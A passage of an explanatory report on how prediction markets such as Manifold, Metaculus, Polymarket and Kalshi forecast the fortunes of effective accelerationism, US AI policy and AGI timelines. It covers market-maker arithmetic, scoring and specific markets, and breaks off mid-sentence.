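# Prediction markets on effective accelerationism and AI progress

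## What is effective accelerationism, and how does a prediction market turn bets into a probability?

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement, begun online in 2022, that favours speeding up technological progress, especially in AI, and opposes restraints on it. A prediction market trades contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, so the price can be read as a probability. On a handful of websites, mainly Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and Kalshi, people forecast how the movement will fare, what course AI policy will take and when advanced AI will arrive. Journalists and parties to the debate often quote the resulting numbers as what people believe. Whether that is justified depends a good deal on how the numbers are produced, which differs from site to site.

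### The movement and its quarrel

A pseudonymous Twitter user, "Beff Jezos", announced e/acc in May 2022. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, some of his peers were pleased, others were critical, and several asked what the word meant. Guillaume Verdon is the physicist behind the account, and the encyclopedia article *Effective accelerationism* lists him and a second pseudonymous writer, bayeslord, as the founders. The name began as a joke about effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists rank AI among the gravest dangers to humanity. In a March 2023 audio discussion with the investor Marc Andreessen, transcribed in *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, Beff Jezos recalled that effective altruism was popular and "we decided to troll them a bit".

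In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) base the doctrine on thermodynamics. They adopt the physicist Jeremy England's theory that living matter arranges itself to draw energy from its surroundings and keep itself going. From this they infer that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy. They treat evolution as a special case of this principle and intelligence as a faster version of the same process. They also describe firms and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and capitalism, which moves resources towards those that are useful to civilisation, as a form of intelligence.

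Beff Jezos and bayeslord also borrow from the biologist and statistician R. A. Fisher to support their politics. Fisher's theorem ties the speed at which a population's average fitness changes to the variance in fitness within it. They apply this to societies largely by assertion. They say that regulation slows adaptation by reducing variety, and that planners' models are far too simple to steer a chaotic system. In their view, the free market should discover what new technologies are good for. Their ultimate aim is to hasten what they call the "technocapital singularity". They profess no particular loyalty to biological bodies. Beff Jezos describes himself as a post-humanist and expects that intelligence will have to move into other materials to reach the stars.

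They also reply to "AGI alarmists". AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive work, though definitions vary slightly. One reply is that nobody need worry about a superior intelligence without consciousness, a "zombie", because conscious minds would outcompete it. Another is that humans would never have existed if every ancestral species had feared the species branching off from it. Neither reply does much to address the fear that a capable AI will pursue aims that leave no room for people. People have this fear because they already accept that the more capable party tends to win.

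Critics have mostly attacked the step from physics to ethics. One contributor to *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that a thing does not become good because the universe does it, and reports that e/acc supporters reply that fighting the universe is pointless. A reader who commented under the *Notes* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a cancer patient because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. If the report is fair, the supporters' reply replaces a claim about what is good with a claim about what is inevitable. The same substitution appears in the e/acc manifesto that Santiago Cortés quotes in *E/acc rising*, which describes the engine of technocapitalism as something that "cannot be stopped". If that were true, it would be hard to see what purpose accelerating it serves.

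Many sympathisers don't rely on this physics. Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 gave the outlook its widest audience. It argues that technology and markets are the main source of human welfare, and that slowing AI will cause deaths that AI could have prevented. Andreessen included Beff Jezos and bayeslord in his list of recommended thinkers. For readers persuaded by this argument, the dispute depends on how likely AI is to escape human control with catastrophic results, and how likely rules written in the name of safety are to leave a few governments and companies in permanent charge of the technology. People who put the first probability near zero see every delay as a pure loss, while those who put it at 10% or 20%, and who add that extinction is final, think nobody has the right to take that risk.

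These are, at least in part, disagreements about probabilities, and people on both sides often settled such disagreements by betting. In late 2023, for example, Isaac King asked for money on Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, to write a guide to e/acc, which he called a movement of naive optimism and internet trolling. When the form asked what could go wrong, he wrote that few people might share the guide and put the chance of that at about 50%, citing a Manifold market. Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifold, was among those who contributed. He said that he found e/acc intellectually interesting and wanted a balanced account of it.

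### Four platforms

a16z crypto's *The Super Bowl of prediction markets*, a newsletter from the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen's own firm, describes the standard contract, which pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. If the contract trades at 50 cents, a trader who thinks the event has a 67% chance expects to get back 67 cents for each 50 she spends, so she buys, and her buying pushes the price up. A trader who thinks the chance is below 50% sells. People in sixteenth-century Europe were already betting on who would be the next pope, but the modern academic form of these markets dates from the 1980s, when the Iowa Electronic Markets opened.

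Polymarket and Kalshi run such contracts for real money. *Prospective prophets profit* (Schlesinger, 2026) describes them as the two largest prediction markets in the world. Kalshi has operated inside the United States, while Polymarket was offshore for years, where it was free to list contracts on wars and coups. Polymarket was moving onshore in January 2026, when Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* surveyed prediction markets. By then, monthly trading had grown from millions of dollars to billions. Sport made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's, and a good part of the rest was bet on questions such as how many times Elon Musk would tweet in a week. Either platform's total volume is therefore a very poor guide to how much money is staked on a given question about AI.

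Manifold uses play money, called mana and written Ṁ, and anyone can write a question there. The writer usually also resolves the question, which means deciding how it came out and thereby settling the bets. The written rules for that decision are the resolution criteria. On the two cash exchanges, users bet on questions that the exchange has chosen to list. Because anyone can write a question on Manifold, it has some that no exchange would list. For example, when Chen left Manifold in April 2024, he explained why in an essay, *Will I regret leaving Manifold?*, attached to a market that would resolve according to his own feelings two years later.

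Metaculus users submit forecasts instead of trading. They enter a probability, or a spread of possible dates or quantities, and the site scores each forecast once the answer is known. The site publishes a community prediction that combines users' recent forecasts.

Servan-Schreiber (2026) says in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* that play money doesn't have to produce worse forecasts than cash. Traders often assume it does, but he says one of his experiments disproved this more than twenty years ago. He has earned his living from prediction markets for 25 years, so he has a stake in the answer, but the psychology is plausible enough because people on Manifold compete for rank and reputation, and some care about that a great deal.

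### How Manifold came to play money, left it and returned

Chen and the brothers James and Stephen Grugett founded Manifold in December 2021 with seed money from the grants programme of Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog. The blog is a central meeting place of the rationalists, an online community devoted to better reasoning and long preoccupied with the dangers of AI. Larger sums followed from donors close to that community. The Future Fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which gave to effective altruist causes, provided $1.5 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund provided more than $340,000. Manifold, where people would later bet on e/acc, therefore began in the communities that e/acc set out to tease.

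In an early post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Manifold advertised what it called a crazy new twist, in which whoever writes a question also judges it, and admitted that a dishonest creator could abuse this. The founders chose play money, called mana, because gambling law puts many restrictions on real-money markets, as Manifold's *Community FAQ* (2022) explained to users who wanted to cash out. To give mana some value, Manifold let users convert winnings into donations to a charity of their choice, which the company paid at a rate of Ṁ100 to the dollar.

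By the spring of 2024 Manifold's founders had decided that the company "isn't working as a business", as Stephen Grugett wrote in *Why pivot*. Users had bought about $130,000 worth of mana, and Manifold was on course to pay out more than $500,000 in donations, mostly from a grant. Grugett proposed offering cash prizes. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024) explained that gambling is illegal in most American states, but that Manifold meant to use a gap in sweepstakes law. Because the company might then owe cash for every unit of mana, it first cut mana's value to a tenth, Ṁ1,000 to the dollar. In *You probably want to donate any Manifold currency this week*, Thunberg (2024) urged effective altruists to donate their balances before the change on 1 May.

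The scheme was running by 20 September 2024, when Manifold's site described a second market on selected questions, which used a currency called sweepcash and ran alongside the ordinary market in mana. Only people in the United States who had verified their identity could take part. Grugett still had large plans for the scheme in January 2025, when he told investors in Manifold that he was raising about $5 million and wanted to build a "sportsbook for everything".

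Some weeks later, in his next letter to Manifold's investors, from early March 2025, Grugett reported that he had already shut down the cash prizes. American regulators had relaxed, which removed the advantage of the sweepstakes route and favoured established exchanges such as Kalshi. The more important reason, by his account, was that too few people used the prizes and a second currency made the site confusing. The encyclopedia article *Manifold (prediction market)* dates the end of cash betting to 28 March 2025, about three weeks after the letter, so it is safest to say that the experiment began by September 2024 and was over by the end of March 2025. With a staff of three, Grugett now planned to earn money from companies, through a job board and sponsored tournaments, and to make Manifold the leading place for forecasting AI.

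Manifold remains a play-money site in 2026. According to its April 2026 FAQ, new users receive Ṁ1,000 and cannot convert mana into cash. Moderators can overturn a creator's decision in exceptional cases. The main change is that, since January, users have been able to borrow mana against their holdings at 0.03% a day, as Manifold's *New financial system* (2026) announced. This makes it easier to hold a bet that will not pay out for years. Grugett has also started a separate real-money exchange for AI contracts, MNX, which Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 423* announced in early 2026.

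### From a bet to a price

A bet on Manifold may have no other person on the other side, so an automated market maker takes that side. The market maker is a formula that sets a price for any trade and changes it after each bet. Manifold's *Maniswap* describes the formula, which Manifold adapted from Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange. Frongillo, Papireddygari and Waggoner (2023), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of CFMMs and Equivalence to Prediction Markets*, also list Manifold as an example of applying Uniswap's rule to shares in events.

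The market maker holds a pool of y YES shares and n NO shares. A YES share pays Ṁ1 if the event happens, a NO share pays Ṁ1 if it does not. After every trade the product of the two quantities must be the same as before:

y × n = k

and the probability on display is

P = n / (y + n)

Suppose a market charges no fees and its pool holds 100 YES and 100 NO shares, so k is 10,000 and P is 50%. A trader bets Ṁ50 on YES. The formula converts the Ṁ50 into 50 YES shares and 50 NO shares, which is always safe because a YES share and a NO share are together certain to be worth exactly Ṁ1. The pool now has 150 of each, and their product is 22,500. To bring the product back to 10,000 while keeping 150 NO shares, the pool must hold 10,000 / 150, or 66.7, YES shares. The trader receives the other 83.3 YES shares, and the new probability is 150 / 216.7, or 69.2%. She has paid an average of Ṁ0.60 per share,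 which is between the starting price of Ṁ0.50 and the final price of about Ṁ0.69.

The formula for P follows from the rule for how many shares a bet buys. A trader who bets b on YES gets b + yb / (n + b) shares. When b is tiny, this is very nearly b × (y + n) / n, so each share costs n / (y + n). The displayed probability is therefore the price per YES share for a very small bet.

If the pool instead starts with 1,000 shares of each kind, the same Ṁ50 buys 97.6 shares and moves the price from 50% to 52.4%. A market's liquidity is how much people can bet before the price moves noticeably, and traders call a market with little liquidity thin. In a pool that starts with L shares of each kind, a bet of b on YES moves the odds (the chance of YES divided by the chance of NO) from 1 to ((L + b) / L)², which gives the following.

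| Bet on YES, starting from 50% | Pool of 100 + 100 | Pool of 1,000 + 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ṁ50 | 69.2% | 52.4% |
| Ṁ200 | 90.0% | 59.0% |
| Ṁ1,000 | 99.2% | 80.0% |

Manifold gives every new user Ṁ1,000, the amount in the bottom row, so one newcomer with no particular knowledge could drive a thin market to near certainty. Any trader who noticed could profit by buying the very cheap NO shares, which would bring the price back down, but in a market that nobody watches it might stay there for months. A quoted price therefore means little without the number of traders and some idea of the liquidity.

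Liquidity also affects how much a trader can earn from knowing more than the market. Suppose a trader is sure that the true chance is 60% when the market is at 50%. In the small pool, she should bet about Ṁ22, which raises the price to 60% and leaves no expected profit in buying more shares. Her expected profit is Ṁ2. In the large pool, she can bet about Ṁ225 before the price reaches 60%, for an expected profit of Ṁ20. The small pool therefore gives people little reason to spend an evening researching AI benchmarks.

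These profits come from whoever filled the pool. In the first example, the pool began with 100 YES shares and ended with 66.7. If the event happens, the pool is worth Ṁ33.3 less than it would have been, which is the trader's profit on her Ṁ50 bet. If it doesn't happen, the pool is Ṁ50 better off. On Manifold, the creator's fee for opening a market goes into the pool, so the creator is in effect paying traders for information. Anyone may add more to the pool, but the company warns that they should expect to lose it.

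Manifold adds a parameter to this arithmetic that lets a market open at a probability other than 50% and lets people add liquidity without moving the price towards 50%. Users can also leave limit orders, which are offers to bet at a fixed probability, and a new bet fills those orders before it trades with the pool. Someone convinced that people have at most a 30% chance of reaching Mars before 2030 can leave a large order for NO at 30%, and anyone trying to raise the price above that level has to fill the order first. Grugett's *A brief technical overview of Manifold Markets’ Dynamic Parimutuel (DPM) betting system* describes a different rule that the company once used. The probability was y² / (y² + n²), where y and n were the shares that traders held, and each winning share earned a portion of the final pool. A bet's payout therefore depended on later bets, whereas under the present rule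 traders know their payout when they buy.

Polymarket and Kalshi match traders through an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell at stated prices. If one person offers 40 cents for YES and another offers 60 cents for NO, the two sums make up the dollar that one of them will receive, and the trade goes through at 40 cents for YES, which implies a probability of 40%. Without a matching offer, nothing trades. Automated market makers instead trade from a pool of funds at prices set by a formula. Moallemi and Robinson (2024), in *pm-AMM*, note the irony that economists invented them for prediction markets, yet most of the volume in cryptocurrency-based prediction markets runs through order books. They suggest that existing formulas suit these contracts badly because how sharply the price can jump depends on the current probability and the time left. When news moves the price, the person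 who funded the pool takes the loss.

An order book can also be thin. If the highest bid for YES is 20 cents and the lowest offer is 40 cents, a website may show the midpoint as a 30% probability, even though nobody has agreed to trade at 30 cents.

Metaculus forecasters don't bet money. The community prediction for a yes/no question is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. If five equally weighted forecasts are 20%, 30%, 35%, 40% and 90%, the community prediction is 35%, and it stays at 35% if the highest forecast rises to 99%. On Manifold, the person who made that highest forecast could move the price a long way alone, given a large balance and the confidence to bet it. The median limits the influence of an extreme forecaster, even when that person knows something the others don't.

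### Two ways to score a forecast

A 70% forecast isn't wrong just because the event doesn't happen, so judging forecasters takes many forecasts. The people who run and study these sites mostly use two measures.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of events. If a site is well calibrated, about 70% of the events it gives a 70% chance will happen. If only four in ten happen, the site is overconfident at that level. On a market page from its cash-prize period, Manifold said its forecasts were on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability. Such a claim can only be about groups of questions, because nobody can observe the true probability of a single event.

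The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

Calibration and Brier scores can disagree. Suppose seven of ten questions come out YES. A forecaster who says 70% every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. A second forecaster, who says 90% on the seven and 10% on the other three, gets a better score of 0.01. Strictly speaking, she is badly calibrated, since all of her 90% events happened and none of her 10% events did, but most people would prefer her. But Brier scores depend on the questions. A site full of questions with near-certain answers will score well without any skill, so the overall scores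 of two platforms that asked different questions are very weak evidence of which to trust.

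## What do people bet on when they bet on e/acc?

Bets related to effective accelerationism fall into roughly four kinds. Some are about the movement itself, such as whether its members will gain office or change their minds. Others are about AI policy, especially whether the federal government will stop states from regulating AI. A third kind is about technical milestones, from next week's model release to AGI. The fourth is about the future accelerationists expect, with fast growth, plentiful energy and machines that do the work. Technical questions are the most common and draw the most money. Bets on the movement itself are few and tiny, and bets on the accelerationist future are mainly questions about single inventions.

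### An e/acc in the White House

The most direct bet on the movement's influence was Manifold's *Will an effective accelerationist (e/acc) be in an important AI policy role*, which covered White House roles up to the end of 2025. A person counted as an e/acc if they had called themselves one before the appointment and had not taken it back. The role could be a leadership post in the executive branch or a "newsworthy" job advising on or drafting AI policy. The creator's examples ranged from the Secretary of Commerce to anyone reported to have helped write an executive order on AI.

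In December 2024 a trader, Charles Foster, pointed out that Sriram Krishnan of a16z, Andreessen's firm, would become senior policy adviser on AI at the White House science office. Foster linked to three of Krishnan's posts. In one, an e/acc leader had complained that no e/accs were invited to Davos, and Krishnan replied that he would be there and would "plant the e/acc flag". The creator accepted this as Krishnan describing himself as e/acc and agreed that the job was official and about AI, which left the question of whether it was "important". Krishnan would qualify if he advised the president directly, drafted policy, made the news or was one of the main AI advisers, but not if he was just one member of a large panel. The creator proposed to wait and see.

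The price of YES on Manifold then drifted down. It was 56% on 3 April 2025, 54% on 24 May and 42% on 2 November. On 20 November, after another user drew attention to the market, its creator wrote that Krishnan "looks like he counts" and resolved it YES.

Traders might have doubted that Krishnan would take the job or that the creator would rule it important, and the price alone can't show how much each doubt mattered. Someone who gave him an 80% chance of serving and a 70% chance of then being judged important would value YES at 56%, as would someone who put those chances at 60% and 93%. The comments help a little. Doubt about "self-described" can't have mattered much after December, because the creator had already accepted the Davos post. The meaning of "important" was openly unsettled, and Foster conceded that it might be impossible to tell how important a given adviser is. But the only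 trader who explained a large sale, of Ṁ1,040 of YES, said that an online controversy about Krishnan had made him less likely to fill the role.

That explains the 56% price in April fairly well, but not the 42% price in November, when anyone could look up whether Krishnan was working in the White House. The low volume of trading explains the fall better. People traded Ṁ30 between the April and May copies of the page and Ṁ250 between May and November, and the number of traders rose by one each time. In a pool that holds 1,000 shares of each kind at 50%, a single Ṁ30 bet on NO lowers the price from 56% to 54%, and a single Ṁ250 bet lowers it from 54% to 42%, so two people could have caused the entire decline. A trader who was certain of YES in early November could have made about Ṁ266 by betting Ṁ250, so evidently few people were looking at the market.

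Sixteen people traded about Ṁ5,400, and three of them made nearly all the profit on the market's leaderboard. The page tags the creator's final comment with a purchase of Ṁ250 of YES, so the creator had apparently joined the winning side just before settling the bets. The outcome is weak evidence about e/acc, because one appointee and one lighthearted post were enough for YES, and the result would have been the same if the administration had chosen Krishnan for reasons unrelated to the movement.

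### A political spectrum and a change of sides

At the end of 2023 Politico reported that supporters of effective altruism had become influential in Washington, and that accelerationists and advocates of open-source AI were planning to fight back. A Manifold user responded by creating the market *Will effective altruism and effective accelerationism become a political spectrum in 2024?*. No official source could settle the question, so the creator promised to poll Manifold's users for a week at the turn of the year on whether effective altruism and e/acc were political movements. The market would resolve YES only if "both" was the most popular answer among people with an opinion.

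The title and the poll are about different questions. Two movements can both be political without being opposite ends of a spectrum, as with environmentalism and trade unionism. Traders had to guess how a handful of strangers would read the word "political". On 20 September 2024, the Manifold page showed 28 traders and a 12% probability of YES. Nine people then voted for "neither" and five for "both", and the market resolved NO on 11 January 2025, with 30 traders and a top profit of Ṁ32. If three of the nine had voted for "both" instead, it would have resolved YES, and the rules did not bar traders from voting in the poll.

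The definitions in Manifold's *Will any prominent e/accs switch sides to Notkilleveryoneism after examining the arguments in detail* favour Notkilleveryoneism, the view that sufficiently advanced AI could kill everyone and that alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, needs far more resources. The market defines e/acc as the belief that nobody need worry about alignment because "our benevolent and highly competent corporate/government overlords" will do as much of it as necessary. Beff Jezos and bayeslord would hardly recognise their views in this definition, because they think planners are incapable of steering a complex society.

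The market's writer hoped that a prominent supporter of e/acc would change their mind after a detailed study of the arguments. The comments include a reading list of books, videos and essays on the dangers of AI, and a comparison with Richard Muller, a professor who took money from the Koch brothers to criticise climate science and announced in 2012 that he had come to accept it. The rules didn't define "prominent", which was the first thing anyone asked about. Later, someone who had bet on YES asked whether the market could be resolved because the account xlr8harder had disappeared from Twitter, but deleting an account doesn't show that its owner was persuaded by the arguments.

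Another user wrote a roughly opposite market about Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. In Manifold's *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying*, traders bet on whether he would then admit that he was wrong. The admission must be "unambiguous and thorough" and come within 24 months, and the bets are void if everyone dies in that time.

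Some questions are hostile. Manifold's *Will Extropic be found to be fraudulent by 2026?* is about the company that Verdon founded, and the user who wrote it listed secrecy and the lack of a working product among the warning signs. Many honest young hardware companies show both, so the question is evidence only of its writer's suspicions.

All of these markets are small compared with those Manifold's users trade on about their own circle. *Markets by Cade Mataya*, from Accrue, a site that lists Manifold questions by author, shows 318 traders on whether effective altruism would suffer another major scandal in 2023. In Accrue's *Markets by Gman*, 34 people traded on whether the American cover of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, would change before release, more than twice as many as traded on an e/acc in the White House.

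### Policy

Accelerationists have more at stake in legislation, and one market on it drew much more trading. In May 2025 a House committee put a ten-year ban on state and local AI regulation into that year's budget bill. Lawyers call this kind of federal override of state law pre-emption. On Manifold's *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?* (2025), 61 people traded about Ṁ120,000, roughly 22 times the volume of the White House market.

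Much of the argument there was about procedure. The Senate can pass a budget bill by a simple majority, but the Byrd rule keeps out provisions that have little to do with the budget. Senator Ted Cruz tried to get around this by rewriting the ban as a condition for federal broadband money. One trader thought people betting on YES had missed that the Senate would in effect have to end the filibuster. Another replied that winning over enough Democrats was more likely, though still unlikely. Someone who had sold Ṁ1,646 of YES asked whether the current version would even count.

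The Senate removed the ban on 1 July, and the market resolved NO. The vote was 99 to 1, according to the Center for American Progress (2025), a think tank that opposed the ban. In the comments, one person who bought YES wrote that AI was a hundred times more important than human rights. Another commenter was relieved at the result but sorry that Senator Marsha Blackburn had not mentioned existential risk in her case against the ban.

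Later questions were worded more carefully. Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* (2025) covers any federal law that expressly overrides some state AI rules or penalises states for having them. A federal rule that conflicts with a state's without expressly overriding it does not count, and neither does an executive order. The exclusion of executive orders soon mattered, because President Trump signed one against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. State of AI's *Federal vs state AI regulation* explains that the order's fate depends on the courts, while an Act of Congress with an express pre-emption clause would settle the matter. YES stood at 38% on the Manifold page of 24 November, with six traders, and at 24% four months later, with 13. The order may have made a law seem less urgent, or traders may have seen time running out. With so few traders, the fall may also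 reflect a single person's bet.

Manifold's *Will a federal moratorium on ~all state level AI regulation* (2025), created by a different user, covers a broader ban over a longer period. It resolves YES only if a moratorium is in place before 2030 and applies to most kinds of state regulation, including rules on liability and catastrophic risk. The moratorium could come from Congress, from a court ruling that stands, or from executive action that costs the offending states more than $10 billion. A narrow Act passed in 2026 would therefore resolve only the first market YES, while a sweeping court ruling that year would resolve only the second YES.

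Manifold's *Will federal legislation pre-empt CA SB 53 by Nov 2028?* (2025) concerns a California law that requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The market resolves NO if California repeals the law before federal legislation pre-empts it. Accelerationists would celebrate a repeal, but everyone who had bet YES because they expected accelerationists to succeed would lose.

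The two large cash exchanges list contracts on the opposite outcome, a federal law that restrains AI. Kalshi's *AILEGISLATION* pays out if a law limits how companies train products based on large language models (the systems behind chatbots), bans creating such products, bars certain uses of them or restricts foreign trade in them. Polymarket's rules, which the tracking site Orrery reproduces in *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*, omit foreign trade but include any requirement for human oversight. A ban on one narrow use would be enough for a payout on either exchange. An export control aimed at China would also count as AI regulation on Kalshi, though many people who want America to race ahead in AI would favour it.

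Almost nobody was trading the Kalshi contract. ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?* recorded $31 of trades in the 24 hours before its June reading. Kalshi lets one member hold up to $25,000 of the contract, over three times the total ever traded in it. On Polymarket, the price rose ten points in the week to 25 April 2026, and Orrery warned that small orders could move the price.

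Accelerationists also want power plants and data centers built quickly. On Polymarket, people can bet on a halt to construction. The contract pays if a bill that suspends approvals for new AI data centers "anywhere in the United States" becomes law by the end of 2026, according to the rules copied in *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?* (2025). According to Orrery, the price had climbed by more than 30 points to about 85 cents just before Maine's governor decided on what would have been the first statewide freeze. Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reported that she vetoed it on 24 April. Five days later, the state's House voted 72 to 65 to override her, short of the two-thirds it needed, according to *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills’ veto* (Budion, 2026).

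Even so, an automated summary attached to *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027* said the market leaned firmly towards YES after the veto. It cited pauses in more than 100 places, including an 18-month ban in Manitowoc County and a 60-day restriction in Durham. If such measures count, the price did not measure the chance of a national halt, or even a state one, but it is unclear whether a county's pause is a "bill". Struct's *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?* listed the contract as still open on 12 June, so the local bans had not yet led to a resolution.

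The treaty that accelerationists fear most is an option in *AI Singularity (props)*, a Manifold market that an AI system manages. A user suggested adding a formal international slowdown of AI research, and another user asked for clearer criteria. The system then wrote rules that would count a treaty signed by any two of eight major powers, but in the same comment it retitled the option to require both the United States and China as signatories. A treaty between France and Germany would therefore meet the rules but not match the title.

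These are the latest available prices for the open policy questions, some of them many months old.

| Question | Price of YES | Date | Size | Price from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal law overriding some state AI rules by 3 January 2027 | 24% | 24 March 2026 | 13 traders, Ṁ2,300 | Manifold |
| Moratorium on most state AI regulation before 2030 | 34% | 16 December 2025 | 5 traders, Ṁ550 | Manifold |
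| Federal AI safety law by the end of 2026 (Polymarket) | 27% | 25 April 2026 | $12,500 in open offers | Orrery |
| Federal restriction on language-model products by 1 January 2027 (Kalshi) | 17% | 3 June 2026 | $7,100 traded in all | ClearMarket |
| Moratorium on AI data centers anywhere in the US by the end of 2026 (Polymarket) | about 85% | late April 2026 | 260 traders, $38,162 by 12 June | Orrery |
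| US–China agreement restricting frontier AI before 2027 | 6% | 10 March 2026 | 10 traders across all the market's options | Manifold |

The contracts in the first, third and fourth rows could all pay out because of a single Act, if Congress overrode the states' AI laws and, as part of a deal, banned some particular use of chatbots. The first row's odds therefore can't be read as the chance of an accelerationist victory, or the third and fourth rows' odds as the chance of a defeat.

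### Milestones and the promised world

The money goes to technical questions. The Information reported that bets on the latest OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million in one week, well over a thousand times what Kalshi's contract on AI law had drawn in total. Manifold traders also bet on technical questions. Accrue's *Markets by AffinityForTypes* lists 70 traders on the release of Google's Gemini 3 and 39 on whether Claude Opus 4.6 would come out that week. A question on whether robotics would have its "ChatGPT moment" by the end of 2025, inspired by a podcast interview, drew 138 traders and finished at 1%, according to Accrue's *Markets by The Not Too Distant Future*.

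Fewer people bet on more careful measures of progress. METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of the tasks AI systems can manage, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Only 16 people in Accrue's *Markets by Benthamite* had traded on what that figure will be at the start of 2027. Bets on release dates suit traders because the outcome is easy to check and they pay out within days, but a release date reveals little about how capable the model is.

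The fourth kind of question would test the doctrine itself. Beff Jezos and bayeslord predict a civilisation that captures ever more energy, and Andreessen promises abundance. Bets on economic growth or energy use per person would bear directly on these claims, and official statistics could settle the bets. However, users have mostly written questions about particular machines. Accrue's *Markets by Eccentricity* includes a question on whether manufacturers will produce a million humanoid robots by the start of 2028, which stood at 18% with 24 traders. Another, on whether anyone will build a general molecular assembler (a device the engineer Eric Drexler imagined) before 2035, stood at 32% with 14 traders. It is hard to know how rare direct bets on growth and energy are without a count of Manifold's entire catalogue.

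More ambitious questions attract fewer traders. As of February 2026, two people had traded on Manifold's *Hardware Intelligence Explosion by 2040?*, which stood at 27%. It resolves YES only if, among other conditions, better hardware multiplies computing power per dollar or per joule by at least 100 within a five-year period. In the comments on Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?*, which covers several long-run futures for AI and humanity, a trader asked how the market would ever be resolved and what the point of betting was. Someone replied that the price might go up. Another user pointed out a duplicate market, for anyone who wanted to profit from the price difference in 120 years.

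### Whose questions these are

Market questions reflect their writers' interests, and many of the people who write them on this subject fear AI. They hope that an e/acc will see reason, or define the movement in terms its members would reject. *AI Doom Markets*, by Kendiukhov, lists markets he created himself, including one on how AI will kill everyone if it does. He says the probabilities in a newer one, on which organisation would be responsible, are meaningless because nobody has bet yet. E/acc's sympathisers write questions too. After the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore collapsed, one user turned a remark of Marc Andreessen's into the Manifold market *Will Marc Andreessen be right that a replacement to the Francis Scott Key Bridge will not open by March 2027*. Andreessen had predicted, in the creator's words, that the bridge would never be replaced, but the market only tests whether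 a replacement opens within three years.

Some of the writers on Manifold may be AI agents. In a 2026 comment there, three self-described agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 said that they traded on the site and had opened a market on the release of Anthropic's next large model. *Manifold Markets isn't very good*, written by a regular user, calls the site "a weird form of social media" and warns against taking it for the collective mind of effective altruists or rationalists. That seems right for questions about e/acc, many of which read like one side's jokes and grievances.

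Even a well-written question with thousands of traders would not measure support for e/acc, because a price estimates what will happen, not what bettors want. Someone who dreaded Krishnan's appointment could still have bought YES to profit from it. Success in one matter also doesn't imply success in another. In 2025 a self-described e/acc got a White House job, but the Senate almost unanimously rejected the policy that accelerationists most wanted from it. A survey could measure how many people agree with the movement, but the nearest thing to one here was the poll on the political spectrum, which did not measure agreement. Prices on technical progress are even less help, because accelerationists and the people who most fear AI often both expect it to advance quickly and can buy the same contract.

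## When do the markets expect AGI, and why do their dates differ?

On 26 October 2026, Metaculus's community prediction put the first "weakly general" AI system in September 2027 and the first "general AI system" in November 2030. Both dates are medians, so forecasters thought each system was as likely to arrive before its date as after it. In the spring, Manifold's traders had given AGI a 29% chance of arriving before 2029. At about the same time, people betting real money gave OpenAI a 44% chance of announcing AGI before 2030. These forecasts don't necessarily conflict, because each is about a different event, and different people will decide whether it has happened.

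| Question | What has to happen | Who or what settles it | Latest figure | Date and size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system passes a Turing test, a common-sense test and a maths exam, and learns an Atari game | A demonstration or the developers' statement, with a panel of three for disputes | Median 3 September 2027 | 26 October 2026, 1,800 forecasters |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | One system passes a longer Turing test, builds a model car and does well on an exam and a coding test | A demonstration, the developers' statement or a panel of three | Median 8 November 2030 | 26 October 2026, 1,900 forecasters |
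| Manifold, yearly series | Someone announces an AI that can do any intellectual task a human can | Manifold's moderators | 3% before 2027, 15% before 2028, 29% before 2029 | April and May 2026, 249 to 309 traders |
| Manifold, specific year | Employers prefer an AI to a human for remote work | The market's creator, who also bets | — | 30 October 2025, 40 traders |
| Manifold, Hendrycks definition | A system on sale scores above 95% on a ten-part test of mental abilities | The test's authors or a comparable third party | 26% before 2028, 42% before 2030, 60% before 2032 | 30 October 2025, 11 traders |
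| Manifold, poll majority | Most voters in a yearly poll say that AGI existed | The voters | 17% for 2025, the likeliest year | 20 April 2025, 5 traders |
| OpenAI announces AGI (apparently Kalshi's contract) | OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI | OpenAI's own announcement | 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028, 44% before 2030 | 3 April 2026 |
| OpenAI announces AGI in the following year (Kalshi and Polymarket) | The same | OpenAI's own announcement | 11% to 15% | Probably late 2025 |

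### Two checklists at Metaculus

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, opened the easier of the two Metaculus questions in January 2020. An early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, lists four things that a single system must do, all of them supposedly easy for a typical college-educated person:

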